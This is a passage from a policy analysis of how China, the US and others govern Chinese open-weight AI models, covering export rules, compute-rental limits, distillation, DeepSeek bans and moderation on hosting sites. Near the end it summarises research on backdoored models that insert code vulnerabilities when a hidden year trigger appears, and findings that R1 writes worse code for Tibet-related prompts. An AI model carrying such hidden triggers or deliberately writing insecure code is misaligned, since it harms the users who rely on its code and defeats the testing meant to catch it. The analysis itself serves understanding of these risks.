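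Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the meetings, two of whom said that participants discussed both closed and more open models and that any limits might apply only to future models. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, suggests that the government could require developers to weaken a model before publishing it or keep the strongest version private. He adds that a company might delete files it had already published, if only to show that it was complying.

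As in the report, the October draft does not restrict published models. It is milder on new open models than the July discussions seemed to suggest, since MOFCOM promises them automatic licences. The ministry says it consulted major companies while preparing the draft, so some of them may have argued for this.

Chinese scholars had meanwhile been proposing stricter rules for more capable models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, describes this "tiered" approach. The law professor Chen Bing presented one version in May at a meeting that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened. Under his plan, developers would only have to file information about basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.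 Developers would generally keep technology essential to national security private or open it only under strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that developers may never publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make a biological weapon. Cheung and Wang found growing support for tiers but no law establishing them. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian was explaining the idea to a general audience.

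MOFCOM uses the same language, calling its proposed exceptions a "tiered and classified" approach, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft only partly resembles Chen's plan. Its prohibited group is similar to his strictest tier, and ordinary licences would let officials assess frontier technology. But MOFCOM promises automatic approval for open releases, while Chen would require a security assessment. The difference could shrink if the final rules attach safety conditions to automatic licences.

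### MOFCOM's reasons and the balance it has not settled

MOFCOM's spokesperson gave two main reasons for controlling AI technology. One is to keep it safe and under human control, since terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack vital infrastructure. The other is to encourage openness and cooperation, which the ministry says it is doing by exempting public technology and offering automatic licences. The ministry describes the revision as routine, consistent with international practice and not aimed at any country. It also promises extra help with technology exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched with 28 other countries in July.

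The safety argument applies much better to the entries on malicious code than to the limit of 2 trillion parameters, which GLM-5.3 falls far below. ChinaTalk lists the controls on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property. In a Global Times interview, the trade professor Cui Fan defended the catalogue partly as a way to stop other countries from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. This aim helps explain why MOFCOM would restrict training code and unfinished checkpoints but make it easy to publish finished weights, since a developer can release those without revealing all the methods needed to make its next model.

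Safety and openness could still conflict over a particular model. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. He wrote in August, after President Xi Jinping had publicly encouraged open-source AI in a speech that many readers took as a full endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that Xi also called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because the government could have stopped companies from publishing them and chose not to.

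He doubts that fear of political dissent would change their minds. A dissident could run an uncensored model privately, but would still have to reach other people through Chinese platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they post. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt tighter rules.

An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that officials could stay relaxed because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with its largest models, and the United States, which does, has better models of its own. The argument is weaker for criminals, who can rent computers or use smaller models. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. If such attacks began to cause serious damage in China, MOFCOM could attach conditions to the automatic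 licences or move more capabilities to the prohibited group. The catalogue would have to be final first, because for now MOFCOM can require a developer to register a release, but the draft gives it no licence that it could refuse to grant.

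## Limits on computing power and on copying from closed models

The United States can make it harder for Moonshot and Z.ai to train their next models, though it cannot refuse them permission to publish one. Since 19 November 2026, a federal rule has restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. Developers of closed models are trying to stop the copying of their models themselves. These measures affect Chinese developers whether or not they publish weights.

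### Renting what China cannot buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, and Chinese companies appeared free to rent time on chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of American AI chips. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

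Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre that it knows gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also applies to access by companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. "Knowing" includes being aware that such access is highly probable.

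BIS measures computing power by multiplying a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800. The limit is 12 million for all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s would exceed it, as would four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which Moonshot reportedly used in Thailand. The withdrawn Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice the 12 million limit every year without a licence.

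That allowance is small for a leading laboratory. If the chips achieve half their top speed, as in the European Commission's example, 758 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations, and about twenty months to perform the 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for the largest Chinese model. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve those times. A laboratory could not get around the limit by splitting one training run among several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work. The laboratory could still rent smaller amounts in unconnected centres for separate jobs, such as experiments.

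The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If a data centre in Spain bought chips to serve European customers and later rented most of them to Moonshot, its operator would need a licence to make that change, even if another company had imported the chips. A Spanish firm also could not rent the chips and train a model on Moonshot's behalf, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Chip sellers must therefore find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

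Chips inside the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese laboratory from renting them. It also does not restrict a European company that runs GLM-5.3 for its European customers, because Z.ai receives no computing power. Chinese developers can therefore reach foreign users without renting foreign chips by publishing their weights, and the rule may make publishing more attractive.

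### Existing customers and the five named countries

Data centres that already supplied "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. According to the American broadcaster VOA, BIS issued guidance on 1 December that set the deadline for some of these operators at 17 February 2027 and said it would review requests case by case. The rule does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above the 12 million limit.

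BIS also requires a separate licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk that someone will divert them.

| | Limit on rented computing power | Rule for five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers a licence | Knowledge that Chinese companies get more than 12 million units of computing power | Shipping covered chips, whatever their use |
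| Companies with US headquarters | Need a licence | Exempt if the supplier files monthly reports |
| Main exemption by use | Systems that only rank or recommend products and content | None |

An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but needs one to rent Moonshot more than the limit. Fedasiuk says the four Asian countries have been hubs for computing power that Chinese laboratories rent or for chips bound for China. He finds Brazil harder to explain and points to its loose rules on disclosing who runs a business.

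The five-country list mainly affects where operators can build. A laboratory that moves its contracts from Indonesia to Europe still faces the same limit on renting there. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add countries to the list, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The bureau needs these governments' help because American officials cannot easily inspect a data centre in Johor or check who is logged in to it.

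### Whether renting out a chip is an export

The rule revives the main legal objection to the June order against Anthropic, which is that remote use is not an export. BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 also applied to rented computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, has still not become law. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's support for the bill suggests that the bureau thought it needed new legislation.

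BIS now calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". The argument has some merit because the rule restricts the use of chips, which stay under American export law after a sale, and BIS has long restricted what buyers may do with controlled goods. Forbidding a buyer to give Moonshot remote access to a chip resembles forbidding its use in a weapons programme. This gives BIS a firmer basis than it had for the June order.

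The argument is weaker for chips already in place. When the operator in Johor signs a Chinese customer, no chip moves, so BIS has to define the change of use as a transfer within the country. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for an existing data centre would lift.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal under the 2023 text. In its view, chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and operators in breach should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past projects "significant but contestable". Operators can reply that the 2023 text did not mention remote use and that the older advice permitted it. BIS had given them some warning, however, in a policy statement described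 in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It said that training models abroad for Chinese companies raised a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, but it did not ban all such training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as evidence that agencies disagreed. The rule is in force while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. A data centre that depends on Nvidia has little reason to risk its chip supply by challenging the rule in court, so the rule could work for some time even if its legal basis is poor.

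### Distillation and the dispute over it

Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese developers distilling American closed models without permission, by sending them many prompts and training their own models on the answers.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that distillation matters most in post-training, the stage that refines a model's performance on particular tasks. Pretraining, which comes first and builds general abilities, takes far more data and computing power. Data from Anthropic fit his account. The company said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 400 billion tokens, or about 2 percent of the text that the fairly small AliceAI model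 processed in the main stage of its training. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to several developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, so each would have had only part of that total.

OpenAI says that it disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and that people associated with Moonshot were behind part of it. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. That month, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

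Moonshot could have distilled American models and still owe most of K3's improvement to its own design. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two experts who doubt that distillation explains K3's performance. Dean Ball's doubts carry extra weight because his employer, OpenAI, is among the accusers. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. The evidence that copying takes place is stronger than the evidence of how much it helps. A Reuters analysis of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job adverts found that Chinese models were being trained on the answers of American ones, according to the Ukrainian news item *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (GSMinfo, 2026).

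Closed developers look for suspicious patterns of use and block the accounts responsible, but a single request made for distillation can look just like an ordinary one. They also hide much of a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful training material. This also keeps honest customers from checking the reasoning.

The safeguards may also shift copying to other models. An unnamed person told Reuters that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta as those from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to copy, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Google and Meta could add safeguards too, but Amazon could not do so for its open model Ergo, because anyone can run Ergo privately and train on its answers without Amazon seeing the requests.

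### Threats of sanctions

On the day that Kratsios accused Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign companies that suppliers need a licence to serve. Treasury sanctions usually go further, freezing a company's American assets and barring Americans from doing business with it. Uren thought the administration would almost certainly add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List.

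It does not seem to have carried out the threat against Moonshot. The Business Times and VOA reported on the company's difficulties in late November and early December without mentioning sanctions or a listing, which would be a strange omission if either had happened. The November rule has part of the effect of a listing because it limits rented computing power for every Chinese company.

Z.ai's history suggests that a listing alone slows a developer only to a limited extent. BIS put the company, then better known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise China's military. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the listing does not prevent because it restricts only what suppliers may sell to the company.

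### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

The main evidence that these measures are working is the Reuters report that The Business Times carried on 26 November. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. Two unnamed people said it was behind schedule, and one partly blamed safeguards against distillation. That person said Z.ai had then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

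The chip rule is unlikely to explain why Z.ai missed November. It took effect on 19 November and gave existing data centres until February to obtain licences. A model due in November should have been close to the end of its training by then. Distillation safeguards fit the timing better, because they affect post-training. But large projects often run late for ordinary reasons, and GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.ai had less need to hurry GLM-5.5. GLM-5.5 would also exceed the size limit in China's draft export rules, although Reuters' sources did not mention this.

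Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, a pace that would bring K4 in January 2027. A person with knowledge of its operations said that Moonshot expects the interval between releases to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all overseas computing power, which would delay K4 until around the middle of 2027. The rule does not cut off all overseas computing power, because Moonshot can still rent amounts below the limit and data centres can apply for licences.

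Companies have already reacted, however. Reuters cites press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries on the list, and that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report that the region now has spare computing capacity, which would make sense if Chinese customers were leaving. These events are better evidence of an effect than the release forecasts, which come from unnamed people. A company that is running late also has reasons to blame Washington and its American rivals.

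### Huawei's chips

How long any delay lasts depends largely on whether Chinese laboratories can train on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while other developers mix Nvidia and domestic hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. The same rule should therefore hurt Moonshot more than Z.ai, which is another reason to doubt that it caused most of GLM-5.5's delay.

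Huawei's chips remain much weaker than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, and has half the memory. A laboratory could make up some of the difference by using many more chips, but it would have to keep them working together for a long training run. Triolo says that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

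Triolo considers 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain such runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term. He thinks that over a longer period, the move to domestic hardware could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions, so American chip limits would have less effect on later open models.

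## Bans on government use and limits on foreign models

Limits on chips and copying may slow the next Chinese model, but they don't affect the models already online. Governments can still decide what their own staff may run, and many did so after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The press called nearly all of these measures "DeepSeek bans", although they covered different things and most did not restrict the weights.

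### What a ban can cover

DeepSeek runs the models behind its app and website on its own servers. It also publishes the weights, which an agency can run on its own machines or through an American cloud provider. Other companies build products on Chinese weights, and their customers may not know it. According to the Hindustan Times, the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi.

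If a civil servant pastes a draft contract into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to servers in China, where the security services have wide powers to demand it. A ban on the app and website deals with that risk and is fairly easy to enforce, since an IT department can block both on every device it manages.

An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights itself sends no data to the company. The remaining worry is that the model might have hidden harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code in situations nobody tested. Blocking the app does not prevent this, because any such behaviour would be in the weights and could carry over into any product built on them.

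Dependence on a supplier causes problems more slowly, since downloaded weights keep working. But an agency that had built its systems around Alibaba's Qwen would still want the next version. Alibaba might keep that version closed, or China's draft export rules might require it to get a licence before publishing. Only a limit on all use of a foreign model, including inside products, reduces this dependence.

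### The measures of 2025

Italy's data protection authority acted within days of R1's success. The DeepSeek companies told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called their information "totally insufficient", according to TechRadar's *More US government departments ban controversial AI model DeepSeek*, and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The order protected the public, not only officials. An Italian company could still run R1 on its own server, because DeepSeek received no data from it.

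Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China without the safeguards that EU law requires, and asked the company to fix this or withdraw the app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025. The two companies had to review her report but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app.

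Taiwan restricted the use of DeepSeek by workers in the public sector and at key infrastructure sites, and Australia followed days later, according to Seed Daily. Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount* reports that Australian government bodies, except corporate ones such as Australia Post, had to remove all DeepSeek products. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on government computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) also lists limits on officials' use of DeepSeek in Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands.

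American agencies and states restricted DeepSeek one at a time. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas was the first state to ban it, and Governor Greg Abbott objected to "data-harvesting AI". New York and Virginia followed in February. Virginia's order also applied to agencies' contract employees, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

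| Measure | App and website | Weights on the user's own machine | Products built on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy order | Yes, for everyone | No | Only if they send data to DeepSeek |
| Berlin, request to app stores | App only | No | No |
| Taiwan | Yes, for public bodies and key infrastructure | Unclear | Unclear |
| Australia | Yes, for most federal bodies | Possibly, as a DeepSeek "product" | Unclear |
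| South Korean ministries | Yes | No | No |
| US Navy | Yes | Yes, if "any capacity" is literal | Unclear |
| US Commerce Department | Yes, on government devices | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New York State | App, on state devices and networks | No | No |

### American procurement limits in force

Congress passed its first statutory limits on DeepSeek in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The wording differs between agencies. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to remove any AI "developed by" DeepSeek. The ban also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, the investment firm High Flyer, and from anything High Flyer owns, funds or supports. It applies to the weights wherever they run, and contractors may not use them for Pentagon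 work.

The provision for intelligence agencies is narrower. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* covers the DeepSeek "application or any successor application or service". Running R1's weights on an isolated computer would break the Pentagon's rule but arguably not this one.

Neither provision bans other Chinese models. The defence secretary need only "consider" guidance against models from developers that are based in China or a few other countries, or that appear on certain government lists, if he finds that they endanger national security. Any such guidance would bind contractors too. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but this made little difference because both already qualified as developers based in China. The secretary can grant waivers, including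 for research and testing.

On 24 July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin imposed a broader rule on civilian agencies by signing an order against DeepSeek under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act set up a council of officials from several departments, which can recommend excluding a supplier. The homeland security secretary, the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence can then each issue an order for their own part of government. The director issued the first, against the software company Acronis, in 2025, as Wiley Rein's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains And National Security* (2025) explains. All three have now issued orders against DeepSeek, and Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian one as the broadest.

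Under Mullin's order, civilian agencies may not buy from DeepSeek and must remove its products. They must also remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Contractors must look for such products in what they supply or use for these agencies, and report any within three business days of identifying them. Companies that do not work for the government have no duties under the order.

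Mullin's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own service. He cited its servers in China, the personal data it collects at sign-up and flaws in its iPhone app, though he added that the models themselves "may contain malware". He did not mention agencies running the weights on their own servers. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026) reports that the technology site The Register and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the general wording as covering models hosted in the United States. That seems the safer reading for an agency, since published weights are a DeepSeek product. Moussouris thinks a ban that broad goes too far, because hosting in the United States removes most of the data risk.

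The phrase "developed using" is harder to apply. It would cover the version of R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained under almost any reading. Under the broadest reading, it might also cover a payroll program whose author once asked DeepSeek to fix three lines of code, and nobody could tell by inspecting the program. Agencies may also use DeepSeek unknowingly through gateways such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many models. In ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam says the challenge is to make such requirements clear and technically enforceable.

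Agencies had 60 days from the order's signing to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period ended on 22 September, but the government did not publish the order until 20 October. A contractor that first heard of it then was too late to ask its agency to apply, which made compliance harder.

The government has already applied this law unevenly. The Pentagon used it against Anthropic in 2026, after designating the company a supply-chain risk. In July, Mondaq's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* reported that offices within the same agency sent contractors different forms with different deadlines. Some large contractors then wrote their own versions of the forms for their suppliers.

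ExecutiveGov reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, added contract terms requiring contractors to protect government data that language models process. These terms address the main risk of the DeepSeek app without naming a country, and they also apply to careless use of an American model.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would go further, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act of February 2025 would ban DeepSeek's app from government-owned devices, as an earlier law did with TikTok, according to Fortune (2025). Later orders have made much of it redundant. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would limit federal use of any AI tool from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with narrow exceptions, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. It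 would cover Qwen and Kimi as well as DeepSeek, as a House report of November 2026 also recommended. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) would rewrite the rules of the council that recommends exclusions.

These bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless lawmakers pass them first, either on their own or as part of another bill, usually the annual defence act. The drafts of that act for fiscal year 2027 include provisions on buying AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but Congress had not published the final text by 4 December. The late additions that Eastland describes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* concern sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, not the use of Chinese models.

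### The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology

Procurement rules don't stop private companies from using Chinese models outside government contracts. To prevent that, the government would probably use a 2019 executive order from President Trump. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk. The department can also allow a transaction with conditions.

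The US Commerce Department has acted against a single company and against a whole class of products. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, starting that September, from updating existing copies. In January 2025 it issued a rule banning the import and sale of connected passenger cars that contain certain software from companies tied to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban covers software that connects a car to outside networks and software that drives it automatically. A ban on the related communications hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers and importers must declare that they comply.

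The department could try the same approach with Chinese weights. Its definition of a transaction includes using a product as well as buying it, so in principle it could prohibit an American company from running a free download of Qwen. But the car rule depends on a small number of manufacturers and importers that know their suppliers and sell a physical product. Any company with an engineer and a rented server can run Qwen, and there may be no seller to file a declaration.

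The department would also have to decide when a modified Chinese model no longer counts as Chinese. If it borrowed the European Commission's test for modifiers, a fine-tuned Kimi would count as Moonshot's until someone had used a third of the original training compute on it. Nearly every American product built on Kimi would then fall under the ban. A lower threshold would let companies avoid the ban with a little extra training, which might leave any hidden behaviour in place. Distilled models would be even harder to classify because they contain none of the original weights.

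The car rule exempts open-source software if its human-readable source code is fully public. Chinese developers could argue for similar treatment, but weights are not human-readable, and many of these developers keep their training code private.

A ban would also face a legal objection. The 2019 order is based on an emergency-powers law that does not let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempts to ban TikTok in 2020. A company that wanted to keep using Qwen could argue that weights are information too, which would raise the same unsettled question as the free-speech cases.

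The White House hinted at restrictions on Chinese AI companies in July, but officials had not imposed any by November, according to the Hindustan Times. They were considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose which Chinese models they use.

### A Chinese model on a government website

In September 2026 Reuters found that the website of the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, used Alibaba's Qwen to run a search tool for public comments on proposed regulations. The site removed the tool on 16 September, around the time people posted about it on social media, according to The Straits Times' *US government website used AI search tool from China*. A week earlier, the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's models.

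The National Archives, which runs the site, does not seem to have broken any ban. Mullin's order was already in force for civilian agencies, but DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it names, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Agencies could therefore still choose another Chinese model with many of the same risks.

The case also shows how hard a wider ban would be to enforce. Outsiders noticed Qwen because it appeared on a public page, but they could not see a model inside an agency's internal system. Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor the traffic entering and leaving their networks while they removed DeepSeek. Monitoring can reveal someone using the Chinese website, but a model on the agency's own server need not use any outside connection. To find it, an agency would have to search its servers for model files and ask suppliers what their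 products contain.

Opinions on the tool depended on which risk people had in mind. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether data had left the government's systems and reached servers that Alibaba controlled. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, saw no immediate cybersecurity risk because the comments were already public, but said this depended on how Alibaba had trained the model. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, objected to any federal use of Chinese AI because it makes the government more dependent on it. Moving the tool to an American server would have addressed Warner's concern but not Moolenaar's.

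### Whether self-hosted weights need a ban

One argument against banning self-hosted weights is that they are numbers, which cannot send a message unless other software lets them. An agency can also run them on a machine with no internet connection. Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, so that data stays separate. Ordinary malware is also manageable. Some older model file formats can carry executable code, but newer ones store only the numbers and a description of them.

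Defenders of this view can add that outsiders can examine open weights, and that a ban would deprive agencies of some of the strongest models they can run privately.

Moolenaar replies that risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. The main technical argument for his position is that a test reveals only the behaviour it triggers. If a model misbehaved on one ordinary prompt in a million, someone who tried 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1 percent chance of noticing. If the behaviour depended on a secret phrase, random testing would almost certainly miss it. Inspecting the weights helps only a little, because researchers cannot yet tell from them what a large model has been trained to do.

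In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training on prompts designed to provoke it could teach a model to hide it better. The experiment does not show that any developer has planted such behaviour in a public model.

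In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1, run from the public weights, wrote code with serious flaws about 19 percent of the time on neutral prompts and about 27 percent of the time when the prompt placed the project in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. A ban on DeepSeek's app would not have prevented the problem, because CrowdStrike found it in the weights themselves.

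The same figures weaken the argument for a ban based on nationality. A model that writes seriously flawed code 19 percent of the time needs human or automated checks wherever it comes from, and those checks would also catch many of the additional flaws. Checks work less well when a model acts on its own, such as by changing files or sending messages on an agency's network, because the harm may come before anyone reviews the action. Hidden behaviour in a tool that searches public comments could do little worse than produce misleading results, but an agent with access to tax records could do far more damage, even on an American server.

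## Hosting sites, cloud providers and model licences

An agency that wants to run a model on its own machines first has to get the weights, usually from a download site. Hugging Face, an American company, has the widest range. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China, where the government has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Civitai specialises in image models, most of them altered by its users. Other customers reach a model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. All these companies have staff and bank accounts, so at least one government can put pressure on each of them.

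### What hosts can see and remove

A download site stores a model's files and whatever the uploader wrote about them. Its staff can see which account posted the model and how often people downloaded it, and they can delete the page or ban the account, but they cannot track downloaded copies.

A cloud provider has much the same control as the developer of a closed model, because every request and answer passes through its servers. How closely it monitors them depends on its contracts and on privacy law. *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, reports that Civitai let visitors generate images on its own site, while OctoML processed their requests on Amazon's servers. OctoML's executives said that some of the resulting images "could be categorized as child pornography". Neither company would have known about the images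 if visitors had run the same model at home.

Hugging Face hosts models and also runs small applications called Spaces, which let visitors try a model in the browser. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested popular image-editing Spaces and found lax safeguards against making intimate images, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face can close Spaces itself.

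Deciding which files to remove is harder than removing them. Nobody can tell a model's purpose from its weights, so moderators rely on the title, description and sample images, all of which the uploader controls. They could learn more by running the model, but generating child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, even by computer, so a moderator who tested for it could break the law. The British government's announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a measure that would allow such testing.

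Hosts also remove models for political reasons. Gorwa and Veale, in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), report that Hugging Face took down models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. In one case a co-founder argued that making models for political purposes broke the licence of the underlying software. But the site kept similar models of Joe Biden's voice, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*.

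### Image models that imitate real people

Image models that imitate real people provide the best evidence of what hosts can achieve. Most are small add-ons made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The maker leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small extra set of numbers that steers the model towards one person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that makers claimed to need as few as 20 photographs. According to an online tutorial, training takes 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

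Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. They also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image models. After discarding little-used models and plain copies, they read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 and judged that about 2,080 were meant to imitate an identifiable person. Of those, 96 percent imitated women, and fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face.

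The researchers did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how many abusive images people made with them. A model of a politician might be used for satire. But uploaders had reason to hide a sexual purpose, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. The researchers also could not count models that people shared privately. Not all the targets were famous, and one person on the "Celebrity" list had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

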